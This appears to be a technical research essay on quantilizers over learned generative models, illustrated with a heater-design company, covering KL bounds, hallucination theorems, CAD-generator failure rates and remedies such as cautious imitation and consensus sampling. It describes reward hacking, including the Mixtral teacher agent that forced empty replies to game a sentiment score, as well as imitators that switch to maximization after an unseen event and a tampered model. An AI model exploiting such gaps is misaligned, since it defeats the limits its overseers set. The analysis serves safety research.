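$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|\hat P) = \log\frac{1}{1-e} \approx e.$$

A model with 1% spurious output has a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from the distribution of human designs. A model that made one hundredth of human designs a thousand times too rare would have a divergence of 0.059 nats, nearly six times as much. Despite its higher divergence, the second model is almost perfectly safe as a base for the quantilizer, while the first may be useless.

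*An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) likewise says that a well-trained generator should cover the data but may also produce samples that are very unlikely under the true distribution. According to a lemma in *Stability as a Liability* (2026), likelihood training does not directly constrain what a model does outside its training data.

None of this would matter if training reached a divergence of exactly zero, because the two distributions would then be equal. It matters when the model can't match the data. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simple model that can only spread its output evenly over a rectangle. Maximum likelihood chooses the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, since leaving out even one example would make the loss infinite. If the data don't fill that rectangle, most of the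 output may be invalid.

The same thing could happen with heaters. Suppose the power of the element and the thickness of the casing are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and engineers always keep the two within 0.1 of each other because a hotter element needs a thicker casing. Their designs form a diagonal band that covers 19% of the square. The smallest rectangle containing them is the whole square, so 81% of the model's designs are combinations no engineer would choose, and in half of those the casing is too thin for the element.

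Hanneke and colleagues also mention the trigram model of language, which predicts each word from the previous two. For decades, it gave real text a much higher likelihood than many carefully built grammars did. Yet a trigram model of the *Wall Street Journal* produced phrases like "ninety nine point six billion dollars from two hundred four oh six three percent". Modern neural networks are far more flexible and make far fewer such mistakes. But for the heater, even a model that was right 99.9% of the time would give a bound of 11%.

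Minimizing the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|P)$, would suit a quantilizer better. It averages over the model's output and is infinite if the model ever produces a design outside the support of $P$. Huszár (2015) argues in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this is the right objective for generating realistic samples. However, a model with limited capacity may concentrate on the most common type of design and ignore the others, which reduces variety and perhaps the score. Like any limit on KL divergence, a limit on this one wouldn't guarantee the ratio condition, but it would exclude spurious designs.

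The company has only a finite record, and every unrecorded design has probability zero in it, so a model that produced anything new would have an infinite divergence from the record. A model could keep the divergence finite only by copying recorded designs, which Hanneke and colleagues dismiss as overfitting rather than learning. Huszár suggests a compromise between the two directions of the divergence, based on adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell real examples from generated ones.

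### Small divergences that don't add up

A small KL divergence between a model and human practice, and another between a selection rule and the model, do not guarantee that the selection rule is close to human practice. Cohen and colleagues show in their first proposition that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a trusted policy and a proposed policy can each have a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from a base policy while the divergence of the proposed policy from the trusted one is infinite.

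Their proof uses coins. The trusted coin never lands heads. The base coin lands heads with probability $\varepsilon/2$ (for $\varepsilon$ up to 1), and the proposed coin is identical to the base coin. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the base lands heads once in 200 flips, and the three divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\|\text{base}) = \log\frac{1}{0.995} \approx 0.005, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\text{proposed}\|\text{base}) = 0, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\text{proposed}\|\text{trusted}) = \infty.$$

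The last is infinite because the proposed coin sometimes does something that the trusted coin never does.

In the heater example, let heads represent a design with a live wire for a handle. No engineer would produce this design, but the learned model produces it once in 200 draws. The proposed program in the proof only copies the model, without optimizing anything. A quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ would return the live-handle design half the time if that design had the highest score.

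The proposition shows what can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. However, training reduces the same divergence that stays small in the example, and Cohen and colleagues note that a small divergence of this kind is typically all that anyone can expect from an imitator.

### How small the divergence would have to be

A low enough training divergence does limit the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

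$$e \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|\hat P)}.$$

To guarantee $e \le$ 1/10,000, which would keep the heater's bound at 2%, the company needs a divergence of at most $2 \times (1/10{,}000)^2 = 2 \times 10^{-8}$ nats over the whole design. A model that builds a file one command at a time accumulates divergence at each step, so a file of 60 commands can have only about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ nats per command.

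Pinsker's inequality is stricter than the heater needs, because it guards against every possible error. It would count a model that produced 50.01% wire coils instead of 50%, which would hurt nobody. For a rare hazard, the company can do better by sorting all designs into two groups, hazardous and not. The divergence between the full distributions is at least the divergence between these two-way splits. If 1 in 10,000 human designs is hazardous and 2 in 10,000 of the model's are, the split alone gives

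$$0.0001\,\log\frac{0.0001}{0.0002} + 0.9999\,\log\frac{0.9999}{0.9998} \approx 0.00003.$$

If the total divergence is below 0.00003 nats, the model's rate of hazards is less than twice the human rate and the bound is still 2%. That threshold is about 1,500 times the one Pinsker's inequality gives.

Even so, the company would struggle to show that its model meets the requirement. The training loss is the divergence plus the entropy of $P$, a measure of how varied human designs are, and nobody knows that entropy. Even if it were known, the company would still have to estimate the model's average log-probability on fresh human designs. If the log-probability typically varies by 1 nat from one design to the next, estimating the average to within 0.00003 nats would take about a billion designs, a thousand times as many as ABC contains.

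### How selection concentrates the error

Suppose 1% of the model's designs are spurious, and each of these outscores every human design. The spurious designs then make up exactly the top hundredth, so a quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ returns only those designs. Someone who checked 100 random samples from the model beforehand would have had a 37% chance of seeing no spurious designs.

Spurious designs don't have to outscore every human design. The table assumes that 1% of the model's output is spurious and that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The first column shows how many standard deviations higher spurious designs score on average, and the other columns show what share of the quantilizer's picks is spurious.

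| Average advantage in score | $q = 1/10$ | $q = 1/100$ | $q = 1/1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 8% | 32% | 73% |
| 3 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

If spurious designs score no better than human ones, selection doesn't make them more common. If they score two standard deviations higher, reducing $q$ from 1/10 to 1/1,000 changes the quantilizer's output from mostly human designs to mostly spurious ones. Demski and Garrabrant describe $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The average score keeps rising across each row of the table, so a company that watched only the score would see no reason to stop reducing $q$.

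*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same worry about its prompt for a capable biologist: keeping only the best of very many samples makes it more likely that the output comes from a deceptive AI imitating a biologist. One commenter on the post argued that this statistical trade-off matters less than whether the training distribution is safe. For the heater, whether that is true depends on the size of the model's error. With $e = 0.01$, making human designs perfectly safe would lower the bound only from 1.01 to 1.

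A model that is bad at imitating people can also force the company to choose a smaller $q$. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human does. Its imitation of a person filling in the grid usually fails, so a quantilizer based on that imitation will rarely solve the puzzle unless $q$ is very low. As with the coffee-making robot, such a small $q$ makes the bound loose, and here the factor $1/q$ multiplies the model's error as well as the base rate.

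The discussion so far concerns a program that trains on the whole record and then selects. In experiments, Carey selected first, ranking the human demonstrations, keeping the top fraction and training a network to imitate only those. If the network is within a distance $e$ of the exact quantilizer, expected harm is at most $h/q + eC$, so selection doesn't multiply the error. With $e = 0.01$, the heater's limit would be 2%. But the network would have only a hundredth of the record to learn from, so its error would probably be larger.

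Carey warns that both the limited sample of demonstrations and the network's imperfect imitation may break the guarantee. Of the three tasks tested, only a pinball video game met the theorem's conditions, and there the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The clearest gain over imitation came from a quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ that controlled a simulated hopping robot, a task where no guarantee applied. Carey ran each method only five times and didn't measure how far the networks strayed from the demonstrations, so approximation error is only one possible explanation for the pinball result.

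## Why learned generators produce designs no human would, and what selection does with them

Two sets of theorems about language models bear on whether a larger record and a better model would make the spurious share of a company's model output too small to matter. They concern hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. In these theorems, an output counts as a hallucination if it lies outside the support of the distribution behind the training data. For the heater company, that means a design no engineer would produce.

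### Designs missing from the record

Suppose the company's record holds 10,000 heaters from engineers who worked independently, and 2,000 of them appear only once. The next engineer then has about a 20% chance of producing a heater that isn't in the record. This chance is the missing mass, and the share of the record that appears exactly once is its Good–Turing estimate. The estimate works because a heater removed at random from the record can stand in for the next engineer's. It has no copy among the rest only if it appeared once, which happens 20% of the time.

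*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies calibrated models, whose probabilities are right on average. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 designs a probability of 0.0002, engineers produce one of the 1,000 about 20% of the time, though they may produce some often and others never. Calibration roughly fixes the total probability of unrecorded designs, but the record doesn't show which of them are real. The model therefore spreads that probability over a huge number of plausible files, nearly all of them spurious.

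Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{spurious share} \;\ge\; \hat M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\text{number of human designs}}{\text{number of spurious designs}} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat M$ is the Good–Turing estimate and $n$ is the number of designs in the record. For a perfectly calibrated heater model, with 99% confidence and vastly more spurious designs than human ones, the spurious share is at least $0.20 - 0.06$, or 14%. The limit can't be much higher in general. A model that returned a random recorded heater 80% of the time and a random unrecorded file 20% of the time would be calibrated, apart from sampling error, and at most 20% of its output would be spurious.

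A model doesn't have to be calibrated, though. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers use further training to reduce hallucinations, and that in GPT-4 this training also reduced calibration.

### New output without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration doesn't help unless the model also stops producing anything new. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to output outside its training data. They make two assumptions:

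- Sparsity: people would produce at most $K$ different designs, which is a tiny number compared with $|U|$, the number of possible files that are not in the record.
- Regularity: given the record, every unrecorded file is equally likely to be something people would produce.

Kalai and Vempala make both assumptions too. For the formula above, they add that every unrecorded design has the same expected probability.

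Das and Srivastava's proof bounds the chance $a$ that any given unrecorded file is a human design. The expected number of human designs among the unrecorded files is $a|U|$, which can't exceed $K$, so $a \le K/|U|$. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unrecorded file, and that file is spurious with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$.

They also prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, spurious designs account for at least a share

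$$1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}$$

of the model's new output. Suppose engineers might produce a trillion different heaters and there are $10^{24}$ unrecorded files. With $\delta$ equal to one in a million, at least 99.9999% of the model's new output is spurious.

The size of the record doesn't appear in this limit. A larger record can reduce the missing mass, and so the amount of new output that calibration requires, but it doesn't improve the odds that a new design is a human one.

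Das and Srivastava tested this on simple models that predict each word from the previous few. In one experiment, they trained the models on invented biographical entries, with details such as name, birthplace and employer, and every new entry the models produced was false. In another, they trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews. A person and four language models then judged whether each output could be a review, and the share of outputs they rejected closely tracked the share that was new. However, models this simple often produce gibberish when they depart from their data. A current language model can write a new review that anyone would accept, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the pattern holds for such models.

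### Designs are less arbitrary than lunches

Kalai and Vempala's theory concerns facts like what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't infer from its training data if the data don't mention them. Other facts, such as 17 being less than 252,395, follow from rules, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong.

The sparsity assumption suits designs well, because human designs are a tiny fraction of the files that a format like DeepCAD's allows. The regularity assumption suits them badly, because an engineer could easily have produced some of the designs missing from the record and would never produce others. For example, an engineer could easily have made a recorded oil-filled heater with a casing one millimetre wider, but no engineer would make a heater with a live wire for a handle.

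Das and Srivastava also give a version for cases where some unrecorded files are up to $r$ times as likely as the average to be human designs. Its confidence is $1 - rK/|U|$ instead of $1 - K/|U|$. This doesn't make the result useful for heaters, because $rK/|U|$ is always at least as large as the chance that the most likely unrecorded file is a human design. If the company is 99% sure that an engineer might produce the wider heater, the theorem's confidence is at most 1%.

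Much of heater design follows rules. Voltage and resistance determine the heat from an element, and the current determines how thick its wires must be. A model that has learned these rules can produce a new heater that works. Other details are arbitrary, such as the temperature at which one supplier's cut-out trips, or the spacing of the screw holes in its bracket. Kalai and Vempala's result applies to each type of fact separately. If 5% of the part numbers in the record appear only once, a calibrated model would invent a part number about 5% of the time, and an invented number might belong to a cut-out that trips too late.

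Missing mass also depends on which designs count as the same. If two heaters must match to a hundredth of a millimetre to count as the same, nearly every heater in the record appears once and the missing mass is close to 100%, but most new designs would be harmless variants. In the review experiment, Das and Srivastava tried a looser measure, counting an output as new only if its similarity to every training review was below 0.95. This measure also tracked the judges' rejections. For heaters, a similarity measure would have to treat a missing earth wire as a large difference.

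The theorems therefore leave open how often a design generator goes wrong. That depends on how well it has learned the rules, which researchers can measure.

### How often CAD generators fail

Researchers who test CAD generators usually first check that the output is a usable file. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026) defines the invalidity ratio as the share of outputs whose code won't run, whose shape makes the geometry software fail, or whose surfaces meet in ways impossible for a real solid.

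This ratio can now be very low. *CAD-WAM* (2026) reports 0.67% for its own generator, 0.74% for the next best specialized one, and an even lower figure for GPT-6 Astra. For the other specialized generators, the ratio rose with the number of modelling steps, so they would probably fail more often on a complicated heater than on a simple bracket.

Objects with several parts are harder. In *MUSE*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave language models 106 detailed briefs for objects such as chairs, tables and card holders. They checked whether the code ran, whether the solids were valid and didn't overlap, and whether the right parts connected in the right way. A model that can read images then judged from drawings whether each object would work.

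| Model | Code runs | Valid geometry | Passes all checks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 90% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 66% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 2% |

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this improvement took about two years.

*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models on 300 single parts each. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced valid solids, and only 432 of those met all the engineering requirements, which included walls at least 1 mm thick. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current models would probably do better.

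If the record contains only valid solids, even the lowest of these failure rates, an invalidity ratio of 0.67%, means that the total variation distance between the model and the record is at least 0.0067. That is 67 times the error that would keep the heater's bound at 2%.

A program can detect and discard invalid files. If 90% of the output is valid, this filter raises average harm per file by a factor of about 1.11, because the discarded files would have caused no harm.

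### Valid designs with hidden faults

An invalid file is the least dangerous kind of error, since no factory can build from it. A valid design can still be dangerous. The heater with no cut-out is a valid solid, and thalidomide's structure follows the rules of chemical bonding.

Singh and colleagues looked beyond geometry. They simulated how generated parts respond to loads and compared the results with a reference design's. Only about a third of the comparisons agreed within tolerance. In one case, a program tied the base of a cone and a ring of bolt holes to a dimension that should have controlled only the flange. Every version of the part was valid and the simulation ran normally, but at the smallest setting the stress was 3.43 megapascals instead of 1.15.

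Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, found faults even closer to the heater company's problem. They gave 12 written briefs to GPT-6 Astra and checked each result against a list of requirements. All 12 designs met every requirement, and 11 were valid solids. Yet some designs had gaps where parts should have joined, or drive components with nothing to hold them in place or pass on their motion. Others had parts that did nothing. A fan heater whose motor didn't turn the blades could pass a similar list, and its element would overheat for lack of air.

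Human engineers would hardly ever leave a motor unconnected, so injury records for their heaters would give the company no warning of this risk.

Letting the model check its own work helps only partly. GPT-6 Astra revised its designs about four times on average in the text-to-CAD tests, and Zou and colleagues found across their tests that correcting one problem could create another. They also had GPT-6 Astra rebuild existing parts as editable models, then changed one dimension at a time. In one of these models, making a housing deeper closed up its holes, which in a heater might be the air vents.

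These tests count faults rather than injuries, so they can't supply $\hat h$, the average harm of the model's designs. Most of the faults would probably just stop the heater from working.

### What selection does with rare errors

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) measures a case in which selection amplified rare errors. A language model answered 3.1% of a set of questions wrongly, but an automated judge scored some of the wrong answers too highly. Shifting the model's probabilities towards answers with high scores from the judge raised the error rate about twelvefold, to 37.7%.

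Random checks were a poor way to find these errors. The researchers tried to correct the judge by labelling answers drawn from the model, but most of those answers were right. After they labelled 58 different answers, the error rate was still 36.9%. Collecting all 116 answers took more than 14,000 draws from the model, compared with 450 from a different distribution in which wrong answers were less rare. The heater company would likewise learn more by testing high-scoring designs than a random sample of the model's output.

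*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the best selection strength is at the peak, which is called the "hacking threshold".

### Exceptions that no record can rule out

The errors described so far come from models that have learned the rules imperfectly, but Cohen and colleagues show in their main theorem that even an ideal learner has a similar weakness. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that takes a weighted average of the predictions of every possible computer program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and programs that predict badly lose weight as data come in.

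Take any program that predicts the engineers well, and add an exception: once some event $E$ has happened, predict the actions that score highest. As long as $E$ has never happened, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight. If the exception adds $\Delta$ bits, the longer program keeps $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Adding this up over all programs gives, when $E$ first happens,

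$$\xi(a) \;\ge\; 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)$$

for every sequence of actions $a$. Here $\xi$ is the imitator and $\pi^*$ is a policy whose expected score is as close to the maximum as anyone likes. The number $\Delta$ is the length of a program that describes the score, the event and the target level of performance, plus a constant for the code that carries out the search.

An agent can therefore switch from imitation to near-maximization while adding at most $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence over its whole future, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. It can also imitate perfectly until the event and use its entire KL allowance afterwards.

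More data hardly helps, because it only removes some events from those that have not yet occurred. Simple new events keep coming, since "the millionth brief" and "the billionth brief" both have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

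By the inequality, $\pi^*$ is at most $2^\Delta$ times as likely as the imitator to take any given course of action, so a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-\Delta}$ that ranks whole courses of action would score at least as well as $\pi^*$. But the heater's $q = 1/100$ corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about 6.6 bits, which is far too short for a program that searches for the best action. A 50-bit exception would need a $q$ of about one in a quadrillion. The theorem is therefore a serious warning for agents with large KL budgets, but it doesn't show that a single draw with $q = 1/100$ would come close to maximization.

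Simpler exceptions are a more realistic danger for the heater company. Suppose its record contains no heaters for boats. Then "engineers always fit a cut-out" and "engineers always fit a cut-out except on boats" explain the record equally well. If the exception takes 10 extra bits and these are the only two explanations, the imitator gives the second a weight of about 1 in 1,000. Given a brief for a boat, the quantilizer could return a heater with no cut-out about one time in ten. An engineer would know that boats need cut-outs too, but the imitator can't learn this from the record.

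### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and the agent, which started as another copy, played the teacher. The agent earned a reward from 0 to 1 for each of the student's replies, depending on how positive the reply's sentiment was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent's KL divergence from the original model over a whole conversation could be at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

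The agents drifted towards empty replies. When the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, and the sentiment program scores an empty reply as neutral, or 0.5. Empty replies are also short, so more of them fit into a conversation. With 20 nats, the agent spent much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and continuing it then used very few nats. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent spent nearly all of its budget trying to force the silence but couldn't do so completely.

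Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the divergence budget did not make the teacher behave more normally, even though it halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20, because the agent had already used the divergence needed to switch to them.

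Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents exploited the model's errors rather than real human behaviour. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour that the model produces once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how often real teachers do this.

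The experiment confirms only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, and the original model gave it enough probability for an agent to exploit. But the theorem concerns a policy that is simple because it maximizes the reward, and silence is simple for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to test this part of the theory. They used one task, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

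The selection was also much stronger than the heater company's. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of up to 10 nats could have a $q$ as low as 1 in 22,000, and one with up to 20 nats could have a $q$ as low as 1 in 485 million. With $q = 1/100$, the divergence is at most 4.6 nats.

### Carey's three control tasks

The main experiments on quantilizers date from 2019, when Carey compared networks trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized a flawed score.

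| Task | Demonstrations | Score | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

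Carey's description of the methods gives values of $q$ from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results are for 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/100. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers by the designer's standard in all three tasks. The only clear gain over imitation was on the hopping robot with $q = 1/100$. Larger values of $q$ made little difference there, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks.

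The hopping robot was a favourable case, because people who leaned it further forward also tended to do better at the real task. Ranking the demonstrations by score therefore picked out good ones, although maximizing the score made the robot fall over.

Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, and it was a weak test. The top hundredth of 380 demonstrations is about four games, which is very little data for training a network to play from images. Even the game score didn't clearly rise when $q$ was reduced, so the networks probably failed to reproduce the better games they trained on.

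Carey also points out that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a planning method. In their work, the flawed score was the performance that a learned world model predicted for each plan. Automated design is similar, because a simulation predicts how well each part will perform.

### Later tests

The more recent paper *From Curiosity to Caution* tests related rules on language models, comparing several ways to choose among up to 512 answers. Its method lowers the score of answers that a second network rates as unfamiliar. This penalty prevented drops in true performance more reliably than chi-squared sampling or best-of-Poisson, which both limit how far selection can move from the base. Combining the penalty with these methods gave about the same stability as the penalty alone. The penalty worked best at a weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and both ranking by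 familiarity alone and ignoring familiarity did worse.

Published tests of a quantilizer on a design task are hard to find, and there may be none. A researcher could run one with existing tools by having GPT-6 Astra generate 1,000 brackets for the same brief and ranking them by a score that leaves out stress. Simulating the stress in the top tenth, the top hundredth and the single best design would show how a hidden harm changes with $q$. Simple designs took GPT-6 Astra about 42 minutes each in Zou and colleagues' text-to-CAD tests, so 1,000 would take about 700 hours of computing, which could run in parallel. Checking the bound would also require the average hidden harm of human designs, and hiring engineers to design several hundred brackets for the same brief would probably cost more than the rest of the test.

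## Ways to recover a guarantee

A generative model's errors can be rare overall but common among its highest-scoring designs, which are the ones a quantilizer returns. The heater company can recover a guarantee in at least four ways. It can do without the model, use an imitator designed to underestimate probabilities, accept only designs that several models agree on, or test the model's output and use the results to choose how strongly to select.

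### Drawing from people's designs

The simplest remedy is to quantilize over the record. The company scores every recorded heater that fits its brief, keeps the top 1% and picks one of them at random. This method uses no model, so it has no model error, and the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times the average for the record. The company can also look up how the chosen heater has behaved in people's homes.

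Quantilizing over a record of existing designs never produces a new one, and the guarantee doesn't cover a recorded heater whose casing has been widened by even a millimetre. With fewer than 100 equally weighted designs, the quantilizer returns the highest-scoring one. This method probably suits someone who wants a new use for an existing product, such as a doctor choosing among approved drugs, better than a heater company.

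To get new designs without using a model, the company has to pay people to make them. If an engineer needs 40 hours to produce a heater design detailed enough to score, and charges \$100 an hour, each design costs \$4,000. A thousand designs cost \$4 million and take about 20 years of one engineer's working time. The table uses these figures, which are assumptions rather than market prices, and assumes that scores are normally distributed.

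| Designs commissioned | Selection | Gain in score, in standard deviations | Bound on hazard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The best | 1.54 | 0.1% | \$40,000 |
| 100 | The best | 2.51 | 1% | \$400,000 |
| 1,000 | One of the best 10 | 2.65 | 1% | \$4 million |
| 1,000 | The best | 3.24 | 10% | \$4 million |

A company that accepts a ratio cap of 100 has little reason to commission 1,000 designs, because the last 900 cost \$3.6 million and add only 0.14 standard deviations.

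A hundred designs could easily be worth the money. With the six heaters from the earlier table, the best of 100 averages 79 watts per dollar, compared with 55 for a random human design. This cuts the production cost of a 1,500-watt heater from about \$27 to about \$19, so the company recovers its \$400,000 after making roughly 50,000 heaters.

The engineers must work as they normally would, so the company should pay them all the same and keep the scoring formula secret. If it offers a prize for the highest score, they will start leaving out cut-outs too, and the base rate will rise. If an engineer passes the brief to a language model, the designs will again contain the errors that the company was paying to avoid. The relevant base rate is that of untested designs, which may be much higher than the rate for heaters on sale.

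### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that keeps many explanations of how people behave and acts only where the plausible ones agree. It works in four steps:

1. It gives each explanation a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the explanation predicts what people do.
2. It ranks the explanations by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
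3. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of the kept explanations gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks a person to choose.

In the earlier example of a record with no boat heaters, the explanation that engineers leave out the cut-out on boats had a weight of about 0.001. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the cautious imitator keeps both this explanation and the one in which engineers always fit a cut-out. For a boat, each choice has probability zero under one of the explanations, so the imitator always asks an engineer, and her answer eliminates one of them. For a living room, both explanations predict a cut-out, so it doesn't need to ask. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it would drop the boat exception immediately and always fit a cut-out.

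Let $\nu(x)$ be the lowest probability that any kept explanation gives to design $x$. If the true distribution of human designs, $P$, is among the kept explanations, then $\nu(x) \le P(x)$ for every design, because the minimum of a set can't exceed any member of the set. The program then never overestimates how often people would produce a design, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

To use this in a quantilizer, the company could draw from the imitator 1,000 times, treat each request for help as a blank, and pick at random from the 10 best designs. The counting argument for samples then gives

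$$Q(x) \le \frac{1{,}000}{10}\,\nu(x) \le 100\,P(x),$$

so the expected hidden cost is at most $100h$, or 1% for the heater. The term $eC/q$, which made the bound useless for a model with a 1% error, has gone. If fewer than 10 draws produce a design, the company has to go back to its engineers.

If engineers answer the requests instead, and the imitator makes a request with probability $a$, each draw returns design $x$ with probability $\nu(x) + aP(x)$. This is at most $(1+a)P(x)$, so the bound would be only 1.2% even if the imitator made a request one time in five.

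The guarantee can still fail if the true explanation drops out of the kept set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of this ever happening is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the weight that the true explanation had at the start. If this chance is $\delta$ and no design has a hidden cost above $C$, the expected hidden cost is at most

$$\frac{h}{q} + \delta C.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the heater's bound is 2%. Selection doesn't multiply $\delta$ as it multiplied the model's error, because $\delta$ is the probability that learning went wrong, not a share of the output that a quantilizer can pick from.

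Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the base for agents with a KL budget, to avoid the weakness they found in ordinary imitators. Since $\nu$ never exceeds $P$, any policy that stays within a given KL budget relative to $\nu$ also stays within it relative to the people being imitated. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Why the cautious imitator is not yet practical

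The imitator worked in a small simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, in which a travel agent describes suitable restaurants for three clients using four yes-or-no features. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the mix he wants. The imitator started with 531,441 possible explanations. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it requested help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Most steps involved no client, so it requested help in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

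Their theorem about requests for help is much weaker than this result. If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$ and there are $A$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The right-hand side is finite, so requests must become rarer in the long run. But if all the explanations in the travel example started with equal weight, the right-hand side would be about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator always asks, so the bound doesn't limit requests over that many steps.

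Engineers are harder to describe than travel agents, so the true explanation of their behaviour may start with a much smaller weight $w$. If the shortest program for it took 1,000 bits, $w$ might be $2^{-1000}$, and keeping $\delta$ at 1% would require an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-303}$. A wrong explanation would then stay in the set until the evidence against it was overwhelming, and the imitator would keep asking wherever that explanation disagreed with the others. Nobody knows $w$ in advance either, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it.

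Small disagreements also add up over a long file. If the imitator has a 1% chance of asking an engineer at each of 60 commands, it will ask at least once in 45% of its files. When engineers supply the missing commands, the probability of a whole file can be up to 1.8 times its true value ($1.01^{60}$), so the heater's bound becomes 1.8%.

The theorems require the true explanation to be on the imitator's list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic. If the list contains only approximations, the lowest probability they give some design may still be too high, and a quantilizer might find that design.

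There is also no known way to run the imitator at a useful scale. A language model produces one set of probabilities, not a weighted list of every plausible alternative. Cohen and colleagues think training several models and taking the lowest probability could be a step in the right direction. But without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant explanations, they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible. Five networks trained on the same heaters might all make the same errors about boats, and taking the lowest probability would not correct them.

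### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use several models without assuming that any particular one is trustworthy. The company has $k$ models and believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, but doesn't know which. It also chooses a maximum number of rounds, $R$. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It picks a model at random and draws a design.
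2. It looks up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that design.
3. It accepts the design with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these, divided by the average of all $k$.

If no round produces an accepted design, the program abstains. The models must be able to calculate the probability of any given design. A model that writes a file one command at a time can do this by multiplying the probabilities of the commands.

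Suppose the company has three models and trusts two of them. Two reproduce human designs exactly. Someone has tampered with the third, so half of its output is the heater with no cut-out and the rest follows the human proportions. The models give that heater probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0001 and about 0.5. The two lowest probabilities average 0.0001 and all three average 0.167, so the program accepts the heater about one time in 1,700. It accepts every other design 90% of the time.

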